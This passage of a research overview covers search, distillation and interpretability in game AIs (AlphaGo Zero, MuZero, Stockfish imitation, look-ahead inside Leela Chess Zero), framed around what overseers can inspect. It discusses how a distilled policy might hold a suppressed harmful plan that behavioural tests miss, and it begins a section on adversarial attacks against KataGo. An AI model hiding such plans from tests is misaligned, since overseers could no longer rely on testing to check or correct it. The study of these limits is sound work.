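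If the network's prior almost rules out a good move, the search may not try it. Suppose the network had given C a probability of 0.001. The search starts unvisited moves at a value of zero, so with *c*ₚᵤ𝒸ₜ = 1 it would need roughly 12,000 simulations before trying C. Until then, the training target would repeat the network's mistake. To reduce this risk during self-play, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the current position, with a weight of 25%. It doesn't add noise further down the tree, so the search can still overlook a strong reply.

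When the search runs few simulations, copying it can make the network worse. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) give an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Playing from those probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search that examines only the two most probable moves picks one of them and earns 0. Danihelka and colleagues fix this by sampling which moves to examine and assigning the network's average value to the rest. Their search is never worse on average than the network, provided the values are correct.

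That condition also applies to AlphaGo Zero. As *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes, search improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough, and the program gets far less independent evidence about values than about moves. Each position has its own search probabilities, but all the positions in a game share one result. If the network overrates a certain kind of position, the search will visit moves that lead to it more often, and the policy will learn to favor those moves.

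Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) address this in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* by giving less weight to uncertain values. They multiply each move's estimated advantage over the current policy by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the error in the estimate and τ² (unrelated to the temperature) is the variance expected among the true advantages. If the two variances are equal, the advantage is halved. Their method improved overall performance in experiments that included chess and small-board Go. It assumes that errors vary at random around the true value and helps with errors of that kind, but it would not remove a consistent overestimate.

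### How game results reach the policy

The middle term of AlphaGo Zero's loss trains the policy purely to imitate the search, and doesn't contain the game's outcome, *z*. If two games pass through the same position with the same visit counts, the policy term is identical in both, even if the player to move wins one and loses the other. The term falls whenever the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's, even if the search's move lost the game.

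Game results still affect the search that the policy learns to copy. *v* is trained to predict them, and its evaluations of positions in later searches change the visit counts that the policy is trained to match. The 55% test also selects networks by their game results. The policy and value outputs share most of the network's layers, so training *v* also changes the features that the policy relies on. When Silver and colleagues compared a shared network with two separate ones, sharing made move prediction slightly less accurate but raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points.

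This indirect route would delay the system's response to a new goal. Suppose the engineers reversed the scoring, so that the player with less territory won. The search applies the scoring rule only when a simulation reaches the end of a game, which is rare in the middle game. Otherwise, it would keep using values that the network had learned under the old rule. The system would keep playing for territory until enough new results had retrained *v*, and the policy would change only after it had learned to copy the new searches. Although AlphaGo Zero plans, most of its objective is in the network's weights, whereas the hospital planner's objective was a number that an operator could change.

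### The strength of the copy

Silver and colleagues trained a larger version of AlphaGo Zero for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. They entered it in a tournament with earlier versions of AlphaGo, allowing each program five seconds per move. They also entered the raw network, which evaluated each position once and played its most probable move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | 3,055 |
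| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The raw network was rated only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which corresponds to an expected score of about 37% against it. AlphaGo Fan had used a tree search running on 176 graphics processors. Two years later, a network trained to copy searches played almost as well without looking ahead in any external tree.

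The raw network was rated 2,130 Elo points below the same network with search. That gap predicts about one win in 200,000 games, although a figure so extreme is an extrapolation. The gap somewhat exaggerates how badly the network copied the searches it was trained on, because the tournament searches ran for more than ten times as long. It also can't show whether the network was weaker because a single pass could never perform the necessary calculations or because it needed more training.

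During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, without having been given them, and later came to prefer variations that had been unknown. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional moves more accurately than the self-taught network (54.3% against 49.0%), but with search it lost to a self-taught version that had trained for less than a day. AlphaGo Zero was also surprisingly late to learn ladders, long forced sequences of captures that human beginners learn early. A ladder can cross the whole board, so its outcome may depend on a stone far from where it starts, which could make it harder to learn than a local pattern.

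### What an overseer can read in the tree

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) records in detail how the original AlphaGo chose one move in an informal game against Fan Hui. The paper gives the network's probability for each likely move, the value of each move after search, and the share of simulations each received. It also shows the principal variation, which is the line of play that the search visited most. Fan Hui's reply differed from the one in that line, but in his postgame commentary he preferred the predicted move.

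An overseer with such a record can compare the predicted replies with what happens, find the reply that made a rejected move look bad, and identify moves that the search never examined. The program picks its move from those visit counts, so the record is more than a plausible account composed afterwards. Go players routinely use this information. KataGo, an open-source program that volunteers still train through self-play, provides the analysis in a teaching tool listed on the Python software index PyPI as *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs*. One display marks the moves KataGo considered by how many points each is likely to lose, and shows the expected line of play (the principal variation) when the user points at a move. Another shows the raw policy's preferences "in the absence of any 'reading'", with no line of play to inspect.

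The values remain opaque, as in other planners that score options with neural networks. In the three-move example, the 0.39 for C is only an average of 70 evaluations by the network. The priors are also opaque, so if the search never visits a move, the overseer can't see why the network gave it a low probability.

The original AlphaGo partly checked its value network's estimates by averaging each one with the result of a rollout, a fast game that a simpler policy played to the end, where the rules determined the winner. The published record gives the two estimates separately, so readers can see where they differ. AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts and became stronger, but its search depends on the network's value wherever a line stops before the end of the game. If the network makes the same error across many similar positions, hundreds of visits in the tree can all appear to support a bad move.

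After each move, AlphaGo Zero keeps the branch of the search tree below the move it played and discards the rest. The training records contain only the position, the search probabilities and the game's result, so engineers who want to know later why it rejected an alternative have to save the tree themselves.

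## Hex, MuZero and Stockfish: how much search a trained network can replace

AlphaGo Zero's raw network finished more than 2,000 Elo points below the full program, but that comparison can't show whether more training would have closed the gap. Finding out requires varying the amounts of training and search separately, as Jones (2021) did for Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board until one connects their two sides.

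### An exchange rate in Hex

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other. Jones set the rating of perfect play at zero, using as the reference a program called MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. On the 9×9 board, random play is about 2,000 Elo lower.

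During training, every model searched 64 nodes, or positions, for each move. Jones tested a selection of the 9×9 snapshots with searches of between 1 and 512 nodes. With one node, the program evaluates only the current position, so the network plays without looking ahead. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, for the same playing strength. At that rate, about 200 times as much training compute would allow a single evaluation to replace a 512-node search, provided each evaluation takes the same amount of compute. A larger network needs more compute per evaluation, which offsets part of the reduction.

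Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. Jones explained this by the same contrast that Hubinger and colleagues draw between solving one position and preparing for all of them. Training therefore takes a lot of compute, but its results help in every later game. The first tenfold increase in training compute adds nine times the original amount and the next adds ninety times, so replacing search with training makes sense mainly for a program that will play a great many moves.

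Training can replace search only until the program is down to a single evaluation, which leaves no search to remove. Neither training nor search can take a program beyond perfect play, which Jones's best agents matched on the 9×9 board. The compute needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column. If that continued, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much as a 9×9 board.

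These results suggest that removing search does not firmly limit what a system can do, at least in a game small enough for a network to master. However, the models learned from self-play in which they searched before every move, so the extra training replaced search during play with search during training.

### Removing search from MuZero

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) examines which uses of search matter most in MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model. MuZero uses search to compute the training targets that its policy learns to copy, to choose actions during training (which determines the situations it learns from), and to choose actions after training.

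Hamrick and colleagues trained versions of MuZero with some of these uses removed and tested them on eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three tasks that involved controlling a simulated body. On their scale, an untrained agent scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
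| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training, and the finished policy kept a median of about 90% of the full agent's score without search. The two large exceptions were swinging a jointed pendulum upright, where it kept only 32.6%, and Go, where it kept 55.5% and its win rate against a strong amateur-level program fell from 72% to 40%. In Sokoban it kept 88.1% of the score, but the share of puzzles it failed to solve rose from 3% to 15%.

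When Hamrick and colleagues limited the searches used in training to two steps, the policies still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. This fits the way short searches add up in expert iteration. It also means that good performance on these tasks is weak evidence that a policy has learned long-range planning. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments don't require much sophisticated reasoning.

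Extra search after training helped little. With 625 simulations per move, many times the usual number, the median score across the tasks other than Go was 4.7 percentage points lower than normal, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. Search also could not make up for a policy that generalised badly. In the simplified Pac-Man, agents trained on a few mazes gained very little from searching in new ones. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but they still scored well below agents that had trained on the new mazes.

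### What MuZero's model can predict

MuZero may lose so little without search partly because its model is not good enough to improve much on its policy. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for short sequences of actions with the rewards the real environment gave. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

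He and colleagues also tested how useful the model is for planning. They replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random continuations inside the model, so that the values could not make up for a poor model. When they also removed the policy's guidance, the search failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. In the pole task it partly worked, but much less well than the same search with a true model. With the policy's guidance restored, planning improved somewhat on the policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but never in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the policy both speeds up the search and keeps it to actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

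MuZero can therefore do little planning that departs far from its existing policy. This may be another reason it was slow to adapt in the test where its usual destination lost its value. The learned model does not fully explain why search adds so little, though. When Hamrick and colleagues let their agents search with a real simulator, the median gain was only about 2 percentage points, so in many of their tasks the policy had probably already learned most of what search could offer.

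An overseer can't read the steps of MuZero's search directly as predictions of what will happen. Its search tree consists of hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, rather than real board positions as in AlphaZero. Training requires these numbers to give the right rewards, values and action probabilities, but not to describe the next screen or board. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues found that the model's predicted states can diverge significantly from those of the real environment.

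Designers can make the hidden states more readable by training a decoder, a second network that turns each state back into a picture of the board or screen. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) did this for five games. The agents with a decoder played the board games slightly better than those without one, while the Atari results varied. Hamrick and colleagues also trained some agents to reconstruct their observations and found little change in final performance. Making predictions readable may therefore have little effect on performance, but designers have to build this in, and the decoder can make its own mistakes.

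### Copying Stockfish

Chess is a harder test than small-board Hex because even the best programs do not play it perfectly. Ruoss and colleagues built a training set from 10 million games on the website Lichess, with about 530 million different positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, which would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. The researchers then trained three transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to predict these estimates.

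| Player | Searches during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | No | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, the teacher | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |

A puzzle counted as solved only if the player found every move of the solution. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the networks can't have memorised the answers. The largest network did almost as well on the puzzles as AlphaZero with search. It failed 4.6% of them, compared with 0.2% for Stockfish. Even this small difference in accuracy matters in a full game, where there are many chances to make such a mistake. With a gap of 412 Elo points, the network would be expected to score about one point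 in every twelve games against Stockfish, its teacher.

It is unclear whether larger networks would close the gap. Each increase in size improved play in the original tournament, but when *CHSM8* (2026) rated the same three networks against Stockfish, the middle-sized one came first (2,403, 2,584 and 2,505, from smallest to largest). Adding layers without adding parameters stopped helping at about 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may take a change in design and not just in scale.

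Some of the weaknesses come more from the missing search than from inaccurate estimates. In a winning position, several moves may all have a predicted winning chance of almost 100%. A search can find the shortest checkmate and follow it through, while the network evaluates each position afresh and may switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by using Stockfish's search to choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network gave all five a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed.

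The smallest network also played worse in unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces before the game, its online rating was 1,539, compared with 2,054 in ordinary chess. The two ratings are not strictly comparable, but a drop of about 500 points suggests that part of the network's skill depended on the kinds of position in its training data.

### Whether scoring every legal move is a search

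Ruoss and colleagues describe their program as playing without explicit search, but it runs its network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes the general method of evaluating every legal move as "emulating a search of depth 1".

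The procedure looks like a planner because it lists the options and scores each one in steps that engineers can record. But the program never generates the opponent's reply, so any foresight beyond the first move has to come from the network's estimate. It is therefore reasonable to call the program a one-move planner that relies on amortised planning for everything deeper.

The distinction matters little for playing strength. Monroe and Chalmers trained a network on 500 million games that the open-source program Leela Chess Zero had played against itself using search. With a single evaluation per move, their network reached 2,347 Elo, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, and used about a thirtieth of the computation. Using the same network to score every legal move raised its rating by only 38 points.

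The choice of training target seems to matter more. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network to predict only Stockfish's best move, it was about 250 Elo points weaker than networks trained on the same number of position or move values. They suspect that training on the teacher's preferences over all moves would largely close that gap. Monroe and Chalmers's result is consistent with this, because their network learned from the search's preferences. However, they also changed the network's design.

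### Current practice

The strongest chess programs still search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) put a network trained on search results back inside Leela Chess Zero. This made the program more than 100 Elo points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measures how much search adds to a trained network. Its network reached 1,658 Elo alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, much less than the earlier ones. The total gain of almost 1,600 points contrasts with Jones's result in Hex, where enough training could remove the need for search. However, the chess project had limited computing power, and its network could probably have improved with more training.

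Engineers have a stronger reason to do without search in robotics, because a robot in a real room has no exact simulator for testing its actions. Saha, Hong and colleagues (*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, 2026) trained robots on tasks such as packing several objects into a shelf, where a careless early placement can leave no room for a later object. They began with a policy that had learned only to pick up and place single objects. A tree search in a physics simulator then combined these actions into complete plans. After each of two rounds of search, they trained the policy and a value network on the results.

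The finished system runs without the simulator or the search tree. The policy proposes several actions based on a three-dimensional scan of the scene, and the robot carries out the one the value network scores highest. Saha and colleagues tested it in simulation on 15 shelf-packing layouts not used in training.

| System | Layouts packed completely |
|---|---|
| Policy before distillation | 13.3% |
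| Policy after distillation | 46.7% |
| Policy after distillation, with the value network ranking its proposals | 80.0% |

The search had solved all 50 training layouts, so the copy probably lost some of the planner's ability, though the two figures come from different layouts. Much of the ability it kept was in the value network rather than the policy. As in Ruoss and colleagues' chess program, comparing several candidate actions one step ahead recovered much of the benefit of search.

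On a real robot, the system completed two of three shelf-packing trials and one of three trials at clearing a table into a tray. The original policy completed none of the six. Six trials are too few for a reliable success rate, but one table-clearing trial shows that a strategy survived the transfer. The value network gave high scores to placing cups near the edge of the tray, which left space for the plates the robot had yet to pick up. The single-object demonstrations included nothing that would teach this, so the preference must have come from the search.

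### What the copy loses

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) gives two reasons why imitating a search is not the best preparation for playing without one. First, the search's visit counts are only a rough guide for a player who can't search again on the next turn. Second, the training games come from a stronger player, the program with search. A network playing alone makes different mistakes and reaches positions that the searching program would have avoided, so it has had less practice in them.

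To correct both problems, Miłosz and colleagues further trained a strong Leela network on games it played against itself without search. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its success at finding checkmate in four moves from 77% to 81%. In 71% of the puzzles the original network failed, the correct move was its second choice. The extra training recovered some of these near misses, but none of the solutions to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%. Overall playing strength rose slightly, if at all.

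Solving tactical puzzles is also only part of a planner's ability. A version that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points in games. Puzzle scores alone are therefore a poor measure of how much of a planner's ability a network has kept.

The evidence suggests that a policy keeps much of its planner's strategy, but some parts more reliably than others. Networks learn the choices that a planner makes regularly across many similar situations, including choices that help only several steps later, such as leaving room for the plates. They are less reliable when success depends on one exact sequence of moves or on following a plan through to the end, or when the situation is unlike those in training. If harmful strategies transfer in the same way, distillation would preserve a shortcut that the planner takes routinely, and would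 be more likely to lose one that the planner must work out anew each time.

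## Leela Chess Zero: future moves computed inside the policy network

Researchers have looked most thoroughly for look-ahead inside a search-trained policy in the network of Leela Chess Zero.

The Leela team trained this network on the visit counts of searches guided by an earlier network. It has roughly 100 million parameters and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. A bot using a slightly smaller Leela network without search reached a rating above 2,600 on Lichess.

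The network keeps a list of 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates all 64 lists. It scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) tests whether the network also stores information about later moves in the activations of the squares where those moves land.

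### Three tools and one position

In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about h4 while it is choosing the first move, and its choice should depend on that information.

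A probe is a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Here it receives the activations and the landing square of the first move, g6, and predicts where the third move will land. If it succeeds on puzzles outside its training data, the activations contain this information in a form that is easy to extract, though the network might not use it.

Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. The researchers make a copy of the position with a small change on h6, so that the knight move is no longer good. They run the network on both versions and save the activations. Then they rerun it on the original, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered copy. If the knight move becomes much less probable, the network was using information stored at that square.

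In this example, replacing the activations at h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, because the two boards differ there. In the middle layers the largest effect is at h4, where the rook will land, and in the late layers it is at g6. The information therefore seems to pass from h6 to h4 and then to g6, where the network needs it to score the knight move.

Ablation removes part of the calculation instead of replacing it. Information moves between squares through attention heads, and each layer of the network has 24 of them. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of receiving and sending squares. If the researchers zero the weight from h4 to g6 in one head, they block only that route in that head.

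### From the third move back to the first

Jenner and colleagues applied these tools to about 22,500 puzzles. They measured each effect as a change in the log odds of the right move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is that move's probability. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

For comparison, they took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. The average reduction was 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% only to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it uses the largest of 61 effects.

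They also patched the attention heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect, and it often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight linking those two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The head therefore carries information about a later move into the network's choice of its current move.

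Other heads seem to help work out the consequences of the third move. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads that connect squares a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. In puzzles with more than three moves, they took the piece that makes the third move and blocked the heads for that type of piece from carrying information out of its landing square. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

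The probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of the network with random weights, reached only 15%, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

Together these results show that a policy trained on search can look ahead. They also count against the idea that a network has no reason to plan internally if its training already includes external search.

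### How the puzzles were chosen

The 22,500 puzzles came from a pool of 900,000 on Lichess. Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that simple rules would not solve, so they used a much weaker Leela network, with only 390,000 parameters, as a filter. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The strong network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
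- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was predictable.

They chose the altered copies in a similar way. Each change had to spoil the right move for the strong network but have little effect on the weak one. This ruled out obvious changes, such as adding a pawn that attacks the landing square.

The results therefore show that look-ahead occurs, but not how often, because the researchers selected positions where it was likely. The 2.5% of puzzles that passed the filter doesn't measure its frequency either, since the strong network may also have looked ahead in some of the easier puzzles that the filter removed. The filter also removed every puzzle the strong network failed, because the researchers could not tell which line it might have been following in those.

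Sacrifices are also over-represented. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original pool, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece the player has offered. In the remaining puzzles, most of the effects were weaker, and the special weight in head 12 mattered less than the rest of the head. Part of the mechanism may therefore be specific to sacrifices.

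### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested how far ahead the same network looks, using 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions, in which the seventh move is the player's own fourth. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they were only somewhat better than probes on a random network. Patching the fifth move's landing square still affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems close to the network's limit, whereas a tree search can look further if it runs for longer.

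The evidence for the opponent's moves was weaker. Probes found some information about the second and fourth moves, but patching their landing squares had little effect unless one of the player's moves landed there too. Jenner and colleagues had seen the same thing for the second move and suggested that the opponent's replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

The importance of individual heads in the network depends on the position. Cruz found that head 12 in layer 12 is important when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the player then moves somewhere else, but much less important when the moves follow other patterns. It is also more active in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in lines that do not. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted roughly this, with fragments of look-ahead instead of one general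 procedure. But the fragments have some generality, because head 12 responds to the same pattern of captures whether it occurs at the start of a line or two moves later.

Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line. In 609 puzzles with two good first moves, the network gave each move a probability of around half. Patching the first landing square of one line made the other line more probable, and patching the third landing square often did too.

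This shows that the later moves of both lines affect the choice. It is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one move automatically favours the other. No one has shown that the network scores the lines on an internal objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of search requires. Cruz says that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

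### Solutions that disappear before the output

Even when the network looks ahead successfully, it may not play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied a version of the logit lens to the same network. This method switches off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and sends what is left to the output, which gives a probability for every move at each layer. In a tournament between these partial networks, playing strength rose from 1,117 Elo at layer 11 to 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the whole network.

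In some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the right move first but the output did not. In one example, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1.

| After layer | Queen takes on f1 (wins) | Queen retreats to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them with nearly the same filter as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the whole network to give each later move of the solution a probability above 50% after the correct first move, so the network could finish the winning line even though it did not choose the first move.

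These cases are not especially rare among the network's failures. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6%. The published figures imply that an earlier layer had solved about 450 of the roughly 1,140 it failed. Some of those solutions could be luck, since each layer is another chance to guess correctly.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to find out whether look-ahead was involved. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, versus 90% on solved puzzles. In the example above, setting the one weight in head 12 to zero cut the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. By their patching measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles they could test.

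They then tested how often the middle layers needed it. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Removing the single weight in head 12 displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, and also removing the corresponding weight in a second head raised this to 44.4%. Removing only the most heavily used other weight in head 12 displaced the right move in 5.8%.

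These are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. So look-ahead still worked in most of the forgotten puzzles, and the solution demonstrably depended on it in a large minority. In the others, simpler pattern recognition may have been enough to find the move.

### Cautious chess

In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the player gives up material at some point, and most of the correct moves are checks or captures. In 68.3%, the network outputs a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to "safety priors", meaning learned habits of cautious play, such as protecting the king and avoiding sacrifices. The term is unrelated to AI safety.

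To measure caution, they used Stockfish 8, an old version of the engine that judges positions with formulas written by people, including some that score each king's safety and each side's threats. For every layer, they calculated how the moves it favoured would change these scores. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the late layers increasingly favoured defensive ones.

To test whether caution caused the failures, they steered the network. They used positions from ordinary games between chess programs to find the direction in the activations that made the output put more weight on reducing the opponent's threats, then shifted the activations the opposite way after layer 13.

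The shift raised the network's success rate on the general set of puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. It also solved 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

The intervention was fairly blunt, since it shifted the activations at that layer by half their typical size. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so the intervention did more than recover lost solutions. It made the network play more boldly, which helps on puzzles because their solutions often involve a sacrifice.

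Sandmann and colleagues considered whether their steering had only made captures, checks and sacrifices more likely in general. Formulas more closely tied to those moves tended to steer better, but three of the four measures of caution worked better than that link would predict. Caution is therefore a likely main cause, although the researchers have not identified the exact mechanism. They did narrow down where it acts, finding that in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles the right move still ranked first until the last step of the last layer.

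This caution is usually useful. The last layer adds about 600 Elo points to the network's strength, and layer 13 alone would find the right first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the whole network solves. Removing the caution altogether would probably make the network play worse, much as training only on puzzles weakened the version that Miłosz and colleagues tested.

Their experiments also show that further training can destroy what a network has learned from search. When self-play rewarded only the results, the network became better at short checkmates, but its probability of producing the full solution to a mate in five fell to 7% of the original level. This decline disappeared when they added a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising.

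### What the search would have played

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the policy plays too cautiously because it copied an overly cautious search. They ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, and the right move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The network would therefore have learned from nearly perfect targets if these positions had come up in training. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the move probabilities after layer 13 were closer to the search's than the final output's were.

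The fault therefore arose during distillation. Most of these positions probably never occurred in the training games, and the network followed a tendency that had matched the search's choices in other positions. Distillation kept some of the planner's look-ahead but also produced this general tendency, which can override the look-ahead in positions where the planner would have chosen differently.

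The search succeeds even though the same network guides it, because it can try a move and evaluate the resulting position. The raw network has to choose a move before it has evaluated that position. In the forgotten puzzles, the network's average estimate of the player's winning chance rose from 21.6% before the correct first move to 75.6% after it. In the queen capture example, the estimate rose from 1.4% to 99.8%.

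Sandmann and colleagues also measured how much search the program needs to overcome the mistake. They compared the normal program with one whose policy came from layer 13.

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

A modest search corrects most of the errors, though the last layer increases the amount of search needed. A policy run without search doesn't get this correction.

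An overseer can't predict a policy's behaviour just by finding look-ahead inside it, because another part of the network may override the result. A policy may also fail a test even though it computed the right answer. If a distilled policy contained a harmful plan that a tendency toward caution normally suppressed, testing its behaviour could miss the plan, and a small change to the network might stop the suppression. The chess results illustrate this possibility but can't show how common it is. Solutions also disappeared in the other Leela networks that Sandmann and colleagues examined, but they tested only one network for look-ahead and caution.

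### Reconstructing the plan

With these tools, researchers can recover part of what the search tree would have shown. They can often tell where the player's move after next will land, which squares the choice depends on, and whether a solution was present before the output. But they can't tell which moves the network considered, how it scored them, or which reply ruled a move out. Researchers also need puzzles with known solutions to train the probes, which would be a serious limitation for an overseer trying to discover an unknown plan.

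Newer methods recover more of the reasons. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed BT4, a stronger Leela network. They approximated each layer as a sum of many simple features, only a few of which are active at any time. One feature, for example, marks squares that an enemy rook defends. They suppressed features one at a time and measured what changed to map the calculation behind each candidate move.

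In one position that Lin and colleagues studied, the queen can give checkmate immediately by capturing on h7, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The map showed that the network had registered that the bishop supported the queen and that the enemy rook did not defend h7. When they copied the feature for the rook's defence onto h7, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%, so the network was using the fact that the rook did not defend that square.

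Using the map, they also found a feature that detected a white pawn on g2, which had no part in the checkmate. When they suppressed this feature, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. They concluded that the network was giving too much weight to defence, which resembles the caution that Sandmann and colleagues found in the older network.

The maps also suggest that the network works on candidate moves in parallel and compares them mainly at the output. For the two most probable moves in a position, the sets of most influential features overlapped by only 7% on average. In positions where the network strongly favoured one move, suppressing a feature on one map had a large effect on later features of the same map and almost none on those of the other. A tree search, by contrast, uses its results for one move to choose which to examine next.

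Much of the calculation remains unexplained. Lin and colleagues could not identify a meaning for some features. For four of the six tactical features they list, their description fitted only about 65% to 74% of the cases in which the feature was active. They also found that language models still have difficulty interpreting the features reliably, so people have to do much of this work by hand, one position at a time.

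## KataGo: blind spots shared by the network and the search

Search corrected almost all the mistakes that Leela's policy made in the forgotten puzzles. It helps much less with a weakness in the Go program KataGo, whose network misevaluates certain positions so consistently that the search misevaluates them too.

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked the strongest KataGo network available at the time of their experiments. They estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, and that with more than about 128 visits (simulations) per move it plays better than any human.

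### Training an opponent to beat one program

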